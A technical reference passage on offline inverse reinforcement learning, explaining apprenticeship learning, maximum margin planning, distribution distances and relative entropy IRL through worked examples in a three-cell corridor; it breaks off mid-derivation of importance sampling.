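# Offline inverse reinforcement learning by comparing expert and sampled behaviour: margin and distance methods

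## The problem: inferring a reward from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Given a record of what an expert, such as a driver or pilot, did, an IRL algorithm looks for a numerical reward under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly so. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell (2000) described two uses for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: teaching a machine a skill by demonstration, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

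The first use matters because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might award a point for every action that brings the car's speed closer to its neighbour's. That rule leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and the designer would have to weight each added term against the others, whereas recordings of people merging already exist.

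One family of IRL methods works from such recordings alone. These methods compare what the expert did with what other behaviour produced, or with actions the expert could have chosen but did not, and derive a reward from the difference. Some minimise a divergence between two distributions of behaviour, while others require the expert's actions to score higher than the alternatives by a margin. They avoid solving a new control problem for each candidate reward, which was the largest part of the computation in earlier IRL.

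### States, actions and a corridor

Most IRL work models the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In IRL the reward function is unknown, and often the transition function is too. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy.

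A corridor has three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The actions are left and right, and each moves the agent one cell in that direction unless a wall at either end keeps it in place. The expert always goes right. A second agent picks left or right with equal probability. Short trajectories start in cell 1, contain two moves and use no discount. The expert's trajectory is 1, 2, 3. The random agent's is 1, 2, 3; 1, 2, 1; 1, 1, 2; or 1, 1, 1, each with probability one quarter. Infinite-horizon calculations use a discount factor of 0.9.

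The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards. The value function of a policy is the return to expect from a given state:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, then follow π ]

The action-value function Qπ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. V⋆ and Q⋆ are the values under an optimal policy.

Suppose every step spent in cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the expert's value in cell 3 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. It is 9 in cell 2, one step away, and 8.1 in cell 1. The discount also affects which actions are best. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar grid of three cells with an exit at each end, only one of which gives a reward. At γ = 0, the reward affects the agent's choice only in the cell next to that exit. At γ = 1, both directions have the same value everywhere,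 since the agent can always reach the reward eventually. At γ = 0.9, the shortest route to the reward has the highest value.

### The Bellman equation and its inverse

Optimal action values satisfy a recursive condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state. The expectation averages over the possible next states. As Murphy notes, Q⋆ is the only function that satisfies this equation.

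Moving one term to the other side gives the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

Read this way, the formula recovers the reward for a state-action pair from an action-value function by subtracting the discounted best value at the next state from the pair's value. The calculation below does this for the corridor, where cell 3 gives a reward of 1.

| Cell | Action | Next cell | Q⋆ | 0.9 × best value at next cell | Recovered reward |
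|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 9.10 | 8.10 | 1 |
| 3 | right | 3 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 1 |

The inverse equation can be used without searching over policies, but it requires the next state and the action values for every action there, including actions the expert never took.

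### Counting where a policy goes

Another way to compute a return is to count visits. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, it visits each state–action pair:

ρπ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expert starts in cell 1 and keeps going right, which holds it in cell 3 once it arrives. Its occupancy for going right is 1 in cell 1, 0.9 in cell 2 and 8.1 in cell 3, and all other state-action pairs have zero occupancy. The expected return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward. For the expert this is 8.1, which matches the value of cell 1 above. The random agent's occupancies total about 4.4 in cell 1, 3.1 in cell 2 and 2.5 in cell 3, so its expected return under the same reward is only 2.5.

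Real problems have too many states for a separate reward in each. Many IRL methods therefore describe a state–action pair by a short vector of features φ(s, a), such as speed or distance to the next car, and assume a linear reward R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) with unknown weights θ. The feature expectation of a policy is the discounted sum of features to expect along its trajectories:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

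The expected return is then θ · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal returns for any weights, so a learner can match the expert's return without knowing the reward, provided the reward is linear in those features. An algorithm can estimate the expert's feature expectation by averaging over recorded trajectories. In the corridor, let the features mark which cell the agent occupies. Over the short trajectories, the expert's feature expectation is (1, 1, 1), one visit to each cell, and the random agent's is (2, 0.75, 0.25).

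### Many rewards for one behaviour

Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. The difficulty is in defining "best". If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The all-zero reward, like any other constant reward, therefore solves any IRL problem but carries no information about the task.

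Many nonzero rewards also make the expert's behaviour optimal. In the corridor, applying the inverse Bellman equation to any table of action values in which right beats left in every cell gives a reward for which always going right is optimal. If the table has 0 for right and −1 for left, the reward has the same values, because the best value at the next cell is always 0. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) mentions this construction, with 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, as proof that some reward is always available once the expert's actions are known. Unlike the all-zero reward, it makes the random agent suboptimal. But it only rewrites the expert's policy as numbers, and it gives no guidance for states the expert never visited.

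Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity. An IRL method therefore has to prefer some candidate rewards over others. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other, worse ones.

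Ambiguity also makes a method harder to score. Doubling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy of an infinite-horizon problem unchanged, so a large numerical gap between the true and recovered rewards may have no effect on behaviour, while a small gap at a critical state may change it completely. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare values. They find the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward and measure how far its value falls below the expert's under the true reward. A learner with the all-zero reward might move at random, and from cell 1 it would then collect 2.5 instead of 8.1. This measure requires the true reward, so it works only in tests where the experimenter specified that reward.

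### Why early methods were expensive

Early IRL algorithms, such as apprenticeship learning and maximum margin planning, started with a candidate reward and refined it repeatedly. Each iteration solved a complete control problem to find an optimal policy for the current reward, compared that policy with the expert's behaviour, and adjusted the reward.

Value iteration, a standard method when the transition function is known, starts from a guess at V⋆ and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) tested their method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. With that discount factor, it takes about 460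 sweeps to guarantee that the error falls to a hundredth of its starting size, and each sweep covers 25,500 state–action pairs. The looped methods repeat these sweeps for each candidate reward, even on a task that Boularias and colleagues did not consider challenging.

When the transition function is unknown, the loop can call a trial-and-error learning algorithm instead, but it then needs new experience on every pass. Boularias and colleagues built a version of maximum margin planning that works this way for comparison. It did poorly on the racetrack, which they attributed to the number of samples it needed to find each policy.

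Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, presented an algorithm that avoids solving the control problem, and noted that most IRL algorithms of the time had to solve it. According to van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, practical algorithms still often rely on delicate inner-loop optimisation, repeated dynamic programming or adversarial training.

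### The recordings, and two senses of "offline"

The methods that avoid the loop use one or two datasets. The expert set contains the expert's recorded states, actions and next states. In the corridor, a short recording gives two transitions, (1, right, 2) and (2, right, 3), and a longer one adds (3, right, 3), where the expert pushes against the wall. The sampled set contains transitions or trajectories from another policy, usually a non-expert one. Neither set contains rewards. The sampled set shows what happens when an agent behaves differently from the expert. For example, the random agent's short trajectories include going left from cells 1 and 2, and its longer ones cover all six combinations of cell and action.

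The sampled set is often much easier to collect than the expert set. In a racetrack experiment, Boularias and colleagues used 10 expert demonstrations and added trajectories from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Some methods can work without a sampled set. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, report good results from expert transitions alone, using heuristics to stand in for the missing alternatives.

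In the strict sense, "offline" means that the learner uses only data recorded beforehand. In Lazzati and colleagues' definition, the learner receives the expert's trajectories, and possibly a second dataset from another policy, but has no further contact with the environment or the expert. What it can learn then depends on coverage, the extent to which the recordings contain the relevant state–action pairs.

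A method can also be offline in a weaker sense, if it fixes the reward before policy training begins but then lets the policy learn by interacting with the environment. Adversarial imitation learning is offline in neither sense, because it updates the reward-like critic and the policy together and needs new trajectories from the learner throughout training.

### From reward to policy

The weaker sense is possible because IRL has two stages. The first estimates a reward from the recordings, and the second optimises a policy for that reward. A user who stops after the first has a description of the task but no way to perform it. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) raise this as a drawback of IRL. They also note that the reward may remain valid if the dynamics change, whereas a policy learned directly from the expert, though ready to use, cannot adapt.

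Avoiding the control problem during reward estimation therefore still leaves one to solve afterwards, instead of many, and solving it requires data. A reward specifies how good each action is in each state, but choosing well also requires knowing where the actions lead. That knowledge can come from a known transition function, from interaction, or, under the strict sense of "offline", only from the recordings. Boularias and colleagues used the simulator's true transition functions for the second stage, policy learning, on the racetrack and a gridworld, so that the quality of a policy-learning algorithm would not affect the comparison between rewards. Their scores on those two tasks measure the reward estimation and do not show how well a policy trained on the same recordings would have done.

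In the corridor, suppose the first stage has correctly found that cell 3 gives a reward of 1. The expert set shows that going right from cell 2 leads there, but it contains no moves to the left. A learner with only this data therefore cannot compute the value of going left in any cell, and if its algorithm guesses too high, the agent will go the wrong way. Correcting the mistake would require data from trying that action, which the expert set lacks. The random agent's longer trajectories supply the missing data here, because three cells and two actions give only six cases to record.

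## How a comparison of behaviours becomes a reward

Apprenticeship learning is a simple example of how comparing two behaviours produces a reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes a linear reward θ · φ and looks for a policy whose feature expectation is close to the expert's, μE.

An approximate match is enough. If the weights θ have a Euclidean norm of at most 1, then for any policy π

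|θ · μ(π) − θ · μE| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μE‖

A policy whose feature expectation lies within ε of the expert's therefore earns a return within ε of the expert's for every such θ. The algorithm finds such a policy by generating a series of rewards.

### Apprenticeship learning, step by step

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectation μ₀.
2. Find the weights θ, with norm at most 1, under which the expert's return exceeds the return of every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
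3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, run a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the optimal policy for the reward θ · φ.
5. Compute or estimate that policy's feature expectation, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It is a maximum-margin program:

maximise t, subject to θ · μE ≥ θ · μⱼ + t for every earlier policy j, and ‖θ‖ ≤ 1

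The limit on the norm is necessary because doubling θ would otherwise double t. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. Here one group contains only μE, the other contains the feature expectations of the earlier policies, and θ is perpendicular to the boundary between them. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes step 2 of the loop as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, and step 4 as searching for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert.

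In the corridor, the first policy is the random agent's. Over the short trajectories, its feature expectation is (2, 0.75, 0.25) and the expert's is (1, 1, 1). The expert's minus the random agent's is (−1, 0.25, 0.75), which has norm 1.27. With only one policy to separate from the expert, the best weights point along this difference, so θ is about (−0.78, 0.20, 0.59). Cell 3 has the highest reward because the expert's visits exceed the random agent's by the most there. Under these weights the expert earns 0 and the random agent earns −1.27, so the margin is 1.27.

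The best policy for this reward goes right twice, as the expert does. Its feature expectation equals μE, so the next margin is 0 and the algorithm stops. No reward can now separate the expert from every policy in the list, and all-zero weights solve the program as well as any others, so the informative reward is the one from the previous round.

A second version of the algorithm, the projection method, needs no quadratic programming solver. It keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at μ₀. After each new policy, it draws a line from μ̄ to the new feature expectation μ and moves μ̄ to the point on that line closest to μE:

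μ̄ ← μ̄ + [(μ − μ̄) · (μE − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²] (μ − μ̄)

The next weights are μE − μ̄, and the length of that vector replaces the margin. In the corridor, the first weights are (−1, 0.25, 0.75), which point in the same direction as before but are not rescaled. In Abbeel and Ng's tests on a 128 by 128 grid, both versions converged at similar rates, with the projection method slightly faster.

The algorithm returns a list of policies, and perhaps no single policy in it matches the expert. A user can inspect the list and choose one, or mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory. A mixture's feature expectation is the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, and for some mixture this average is within ε of μE.

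Abbeel and Ng also bounded the number of expert trajectories that suffice for success with probability 1 − δ when there are k features:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The bound on the number of trajectories does not depend on the number of states, which makes it useful in large problems, but it is conservative. For the grid, which had 64 features, it gives about 100,000 trajectories for 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return. In the experiment, a few were enough to approach the expert's performance.

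In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one author drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and after 30 iterations the algorithm had produced a policy that resembled each style. The learned reward weights penalised collisions for the careful style (−0.08) and rewarded them for the style that tried to hit cars (0.23). Two other styles had equal collision rates but different collision weights. The weight was 0.11 when the driver aimed at cars from the side of the road, and 0.01 when the driver held the middle lane and ignored traffic, a style that gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81. These weights make sense, but Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees only the match in feature expectations, not the weights.

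### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, worked on route planning for outdoor robots. A planner finds the cheapest path across a map, and engineers had to tune by hand the costs of grass, road or slope. Ratliff and colleagues learned those costs from example routes, with two changes to the margin. They compared the expert with every possible policy, and they made the required margin grow with a loss L(π), which measures how badly a policy π fails to match the example. For a path, the loss might count the cells that the planner visits and the teacher did not. The requirement for a single example is

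θ · μE + ζ ≥ max over π of [θ · μ(π) + L(π)]

where the slack ζ ≥ 0 permits violations at a price, and the program looks for small weights and little slack.

The loss prevents the all-zero reward from satisfying the constraints without a penalty. With θ = 0, the left side is ζ and the right side is the largest loss of any policy, so the violation is as large as that loss. Slack helps when the expert is imperfect. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that when no weights make the expert outperform the alternatives, Abbeel and Ng's program may return zero weights and a zero margin, whereas a program with slack can still produce an informative reward. Their textbook version applies the constraints only to policies the loop has already found, while the 2006 original covers all policies.

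Covering all policies is practical because only the maximum matters. Finding it is an ordinary planning problem in which the loss counts as extra reward. That extra makes bad routes look better than they are, so weights that still favour the expert's route do so with room to spare. Moving the slack into the objective gives a function to minimise:

c(θ) = max over π of [θ · μ(π) + L(π)] − θ · μE + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

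The function has kinks where the best policy changes, so Ratliff and colleagues used a subgradient, a substitute for the gradient that exists even at a kink. Each iteration calls the planner on the loss-augmented reward, takes the resulting policy π*, and updates the weights with step size α:

θ ← θ − α [μ(π*) − μE + λθ]

Features that are more frequent on the expert's route than on the planner's gain weight, and the others lose it.

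In the corridor, suppose each move to the left adds 1 to the loss and the weights start at zero. Only the loss affects the first plan, so the planner goes left twice, with visits (3, 0, 0). The subgradient is (3, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (2, −1, −1), and a step size of one third gives the weights (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33). Under these weights, the expert's trajectory earns 0, a trajectory with one left move earns −1, and one with two left moves earns −2. The expert therefore leads by 1 and 2, exactly the required margins, and no smaller weights achieve them.

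Cells 2 and 3 now have the same reward, but apprenticeship learning ranked cell 3 higher. Over a longer run, an agent with this reward could step back and forth between the two without losing any reward. The short recording ends when the expert reaches cell 3, so it contains no choice made there that would show whether cell 3 should have the higher reward.

The planner used on real maps was A*, a standard search algorithm for finding the path with the lowest total weight. Training on a single example path on a satellite image was enough for the planner to follow roads in a different region, and training on another example led it to choose routes hidden among trees.

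Maximum margin planning only requires the planner to reproduce the expert's example under one learned reward, and does not try to match the expert's distribution of behaviour. Ratliff and colleagues regarded feature matching as the stronger assumption, since a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations is near-optimal for every linear reward at once.

### The largest return gap is a distance

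Abbeel and Ng's margin, by contrast, is itself a distance. For a single policy π, the largest gap in return over all weights with norm at most 1 is

max over ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 of θ · (μE − μ(π)) = ‖μE − μ(π)‖

because the best θ points along the difference. In the corridor both sides are 1.27. With several earlier policies on the list, the margin in step 2 equals the distance from μE to the closest mixture of their feature expectations. The search for the most separating reward and the search for the closest mixture are two ways of computing the same number.

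Nothing in this idea requires linear rewards. For any set 𝓡 of rewards, one can define the distance between the expert and a policy as the largest return gap that a reward in the set can produce:

d(π, E) = max over r in 𝓡 of [Σ ρE(s, a) r(s, a) − Σ ρπ(s, a) r(s, a)]

where ρE and ρπ are the two occupancy measures. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) identifies this quantity as an integral probability metric, a standard family of distances between distributions, and lists the members that different sets produce. Rewards that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that they change by no more than the distance between two state–action pairs, give the Wasserstein distance. Rewards between −1 and 1 give total variation, which compares visits pair by pair.

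In the corridor, each set gives a different answer. The table uses the expected visits over the short trajectories, which total 3 for each agent, and neighbouring cells are one unit apart.

| Permitted rewards | Distance | Most separating reward for cells 1, 2, 3 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with norm at most 1 | Euclidean, between feature expectations | (−0.78, 0.20, 0.59) | 1.27 |
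| 1-Lipschitz | Wasserstein | (0, 1, 2) | 1.75 |
| Between −1 and 1 | Total variation, up to a constant factor | (−1, 1, 1) | 2.00 |

The visits are the same in every row, but the rewards differ in whether cell 3 is better than cell 2, and by how much. Choosing the permitted set is therefore an assumption about the task, and it partly resolves the ambiguity left by the demonstrations.

The reward class also determines which differences in behaviour go unnoticed. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) states that if the learner matches the expert's average for every function in a sufficiently rich class, their returns are equal, whatever the unknown reward. With a poorer class, the distance between different behaviours can be zero. For example, the trajectories 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 1 both visit cell 1 twice and cell 2 once, so without discounting no reward on cells can separate them, although they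 end in different cells. This is one reason the distance induced by a reward class is not a metric in general, as *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) notes.

### Primal and dual forms

The dual form of the distance searches for the reward that most separates the two distributions. The primal form contains no reward and matches the distributions directly. For the Wasserstein distance, the primal form finds the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

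Compared with the expert, the random agent makes one more visit to cell 1, 0.25 fewer to cell 2 and 0.75 fewer to cell 3. Moving 0.25 of a visit from cell 1 to cell 2 and 0.75 from cell 1 to cell 3 takes 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 units of effort. This equals the gap under the dual reward (0, 1, 2), which increases by one with each cell to the right. The dual form gives a reward for each cell, while the primal form gives a pairing between the learner's visits and the expert's. The primal Wasserstein reward uses the distance between paired visits as a penalty.

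The dual form also connects reward inference with imitation. An IRL method that tries to separate the expert from the best competing policy solves a max–min problem, in which the reward is chosen to maximise the gap between them and the policy is chosen to minimise it. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier result that the order of the maximisation and minimisation can be reversed when the reward set is unrestricted and the objective includes a convex penalty on the reward. The reversed problem is to minimise the sum of the policy's distance to the expert and a term that favours randomness in the policy. The penalty determines which distance is used. For example, penalising squared rewards gives the χ² divergence. Adversarial imitation learning works on this reversed problem.

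### What the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares distributions differently. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence depends on the ratio of probabilities and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one agent is always in cell 3, a second is always in cell 2, and a third is always in cell 1. The second and third agents are both at infinite KL divergence from the first, but their Wasserstein distances from it are 1 and 2.

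The direction of the divergence also matters. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) explains that minimising the forward divergence, from expert to learner, maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations under the learner's distribution. The reverse divergence averages over the learner's behaviour. In the corridor, the expert always produces the trajectory 1, 2, 3 and the random agent produces it a quarter of the time, so the forward divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. The reverse divergence is infinite because the random agent produces some trajectories that the expert never produces.

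KL also has a dual form, but it applies a nonlinear function to the learner's average, so the result is not a plain difference between two returns. The function that attains the maximum depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which a classifier trained to distinguish expert samples from learner samples can estimate. Arenz and Neumann warn that this ratio is hard to estimate in high-dimensional problems, especially in regions that neither the expert nor the current policy visits.

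On the other hand, KL needs no measure of distance between states and applies directly to whole trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses KL on whole trajectories, along with the squared Hellinger distance, to measure how well a recovered policy imitates the expert.

### What breaks when the data are fixed

Every dual distance between the expert and a policy requires an average for each. The expert's average comes from the expert set and stays fixed, but apprenticeship learning has to recompute the learner's average in every round as the candidate policy changes, either from a known transition function or by running the policy. Maximum margin planning also requires knowledge of where actions lead, because it calls a planner. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) therefore classes both as model-based methods.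 Offline, any transition model has to come from the recordings, and it will have errors wherever their coverage is poor.

The reward from the first comparison, which separates the expert from the sampled set, was enough in the corridor only because the expert always goes right. If the expert instead goes right three times out of four, the expected visits are (1.5, 0.94, 0.56), and the difference from the random agent is (−0.5, 0.19, 0.31). Cell 3 still has the highest reward, so the best policy goes right every time, more often than the expert does. In apprenticeship learning, the learner would measure the new policy's visits and correct the reward in the next round, but a learner with fixed data cannot take that measurement.

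The methods in the rest of this reference get round the missing measurement in three ways:

- **Reweighting samples.** Relative entropy IRL gives each trajectory in the sampled set a weight, so that the weighted set stands in for the behaviour of a policy that nobody has run. Its objective is a KL divergence from the baseline policy's trajectory distribution, and the expert enters through a constraint on feature expectations.
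- **Classifying actions.** Cascaded supervised IRL compares actions within a state instead of whole policies. It trains a score function with a large-margin classifier, so that the expert's action scores above the alternatives, and then derives a reward from the scores. The work of Piot and colleagues on the inverse Bellman equation takes the same route.
- **Measuring distance to the demonstrations.** These methods score a state–action pair by how close it lies to the expert's recorded pairs. They can fix the reward before any policy exists.

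Other offline methods keep a distribution distance and rewrite the learner's missing average reward. Garg and colleagues replace it with the value of the learner's policy at the starting states, so their objective needs only expert transitions and starting states. Arenz and Neumann use offline density-ratio estimation to estimate the quantities they need from recordings.

| Method | What it compares | Does it minimise a distance between distributions? |
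|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | Feature expectations of the expert and of each new policy | Yes, as far as the features distinguish behaviours |
| Maximum margin planning | The expert's return and the best loss-augmented return of any policy | No, it enforces a margin |
| Relative entropy IRL | Feature expectations of the expert and of the reweighted samples | Yes, the KL divergence from the baseline |
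| Cascaded supervised IRL and the inverse Bellman methods of Piot and colleagues | Scores of the expert's action and of other actions in the same state | No, they enforce a margin |
| Distance to the demonstrations | Individual state–action pairs and the expert's recorded pairs | Only in some versions, such as the primal Wasserstein reward, once a policy trains on it |

Classifying actions removes the need to know a candidate policy's visits, but it also loses the bound that apprenticeship learning gets from matching them. Ratliff and colleagues showed the risk with a classifier trained to predict the next step of a route directly from map features, without a planner. It typically predicted 70% to 85% of steps correctly, but its complete paths matched the examples poorly, and its loss on new terrain was much larger than that of maximum margin planning. Cascaded supervised IRL also starts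 with a classifier, but it turns the scores into a reward, which a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm can then optimise over whole trajectories.

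## Relative entropy IRL: reweighting sampled trajectories

Relative entropy IRL estimates feature expectations by reweighting recorded trajectories. Boularias and colleagues built the method on maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Many distributions over trajectories have the same feature expectation as the expert. Maximum entropy IRL picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Suppose an expert in the three-cell corridor reaches cell 3 in nine of ten recordings, and the only feature marks that cell. The maximum entropy distribution gives 0.9 to the trajectory 1, 2, 3 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three, because the feature has the same value for all of them.

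In general the distribution has the form

P(τ) = D(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here τ is a trajectory and f(τ) is the discounted sum of features along it. D(τ) is the part of the probability due to the environment, which is the chance of the starting state times the chance of each transition. The partition function Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since θ · f(τ) is the trajectory's return, each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. The model therefore allows for an imperfect expert, whose mistakes become exponentially rarer as the return they lose increases.

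Fitting the model means finding the weights θ that make the recorded trajectories most probable. This requires Z, which Ziebart and colleagues computed by dynamic programming. That is practical only when the state space is small and the transition function is known.

### The optimisation problem and its solution

Boularias and colleagues consider trajectories of a fixed length H. Let Q be the distribution over trajectories that the baseline policy produces in the real environment, and let f̂ be the expert's average feature counts in the recordings. The method looks for the distribution P that is closest to Q while matching the expert's count of each feature i within a tolerance εᵢ:

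minimise KL(P ‖ Q)

subject to |Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i, and Σ P(τ) = 1

Where the expert's counts leave P undetermined, P follows the baseline. The expert need not be optimal, since the constraints involve only its counts.

The tolerance is there because an average over n recordings differs from the expert's true average. Boularias and colleagues set it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean:

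εᵢ = √(−ln(1 − δ) / 2n) · (1 − γᴴ⁺¹) / (1 − γ) · (max fᵢ − min fᵢ)

Their text describes δ as an upper bound on the probability of an error larger than 2ε, but in the printed formula δ acts as a confidence level. With ten recordings, the square root is 0.39 for δ = 0.95 and 0.05 for δ = 0.05. A lower failure probability should require a larger tolerance, but lowering δ in the formula shrinks it. Anyone who implements the formula with δ = 0.05, expecting 95% confidence, gets a tolerance almost eight times too small.

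With δ as a confidence level, the tolerance is wide. On the racetrack, with 10 demonstrations of 40 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a feature that is either 0 or 1 has a tolerance of 13 at 95% confidence, although its count cannot exceed 34. Boularias and colleagues do not report the δ used in their experiments.

To solve the problem, give each feature constraint a multiplier θᵢ and the normalisation constraint a multiplier η. The Lagrangian is

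L = Σ P(τ) ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] − Σᵢ θᵢ (Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ) − Σᵢ |θᵢ| εᵢ + η (Σ P(τ) − 1)

Setting its derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] − θ · f(τ) + η + 1 = 0

so P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ) − η − 1). The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes exp(η + 1) as the partition function Z(θ). The solution is

P(τ | θ) = Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ))

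The multipliers introduced to enforce the constraints are also the reward weights. In the solution, each multiplier is the amount that one unit of its feature adds to a trajectory's log-probability relative to the baseline's.

Substituting the solution into the Lagrangian leaves the dual function, which depends only on θ:

g(θ) = θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ) − Σᵢ |θᵢ| εᵢ

The function g is concave, so any local maximum is global. Its first two terms are the average of ln [P(τ | θ) / Q(τ)] over the demonstrations. With zero tolerance, maximising g therefore makes the demonstrations as probable as possible, as in maximum entropy IRL. The last term penalises large weights and keeps a weight at zero when the model already matches that feature within the tolerance.

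Because |θᵢ| has a kink at zero, the algorithm climbs along a subgradient:

∂g/∂θᵢ = f̂ᵢ − Σ P(τ | θ) fᵢ(τ) − αᵢεᵢ, with αᵢ = 1 if θᵢ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise

A positive weight rises as long as the expert's count exceeds the model's by more than the tolerance.

### One feature in the corridor

Take the short trajectories again, with the random agent as baseline and a single feature, "in cell 3". The expert always reaches cell 3, so its count is 1. One random trajectory in four reaches it. With weight θ, the model's count is the probability that P gives to that trajectory:

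(¼ e^θ) / (¾ + ¼ e^θ) = e^θ / (3 + e^θ)

| Weight θ | Model's count | Subgradient, tolerance 0.1 | Subgradient, tolerance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| ln 27 ≈ 3.3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.98 | −0.08 | 0.02 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the weight converges to the value at which the model's count is 0.9, which requires e^θ = 27. The learned reward is about 3.3 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, and the best policy for this reward goes right. With zero tolerance, the model's count would have to equal 1, which no finite weight can achieve, so the weight grows without limit.

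Because the count here is either 0 or 1, justifying a tolerance of 0.1 at 95% confidence with Hoeffding's inequality needs about 150 recordings. With one or two recordings, the tolerance exceeds 0.75, so the random agent already satisfies the constraint and the method returns the all-zero reward.

### How the unknown dynamics cancel

The subgradient contains an average over all trajectories under P(τ | θ), which depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Boularias and colleagues estimate this average by importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to compute an average under another. The method weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions.

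The baseline distribution splits into two factors, Q(τ) = D(τ) U(τ), where U(τ) is the product of the baseline policy's action probabilities along the trajectory. Suppose the sampled set came from a policy π. That policy produces τ with probability D(τ) π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of its own action probabilities. The ratio is

D(τ) U(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / [Z(θ) D(τ) π(τ)] = U(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / [Z(θ) π(τ)]

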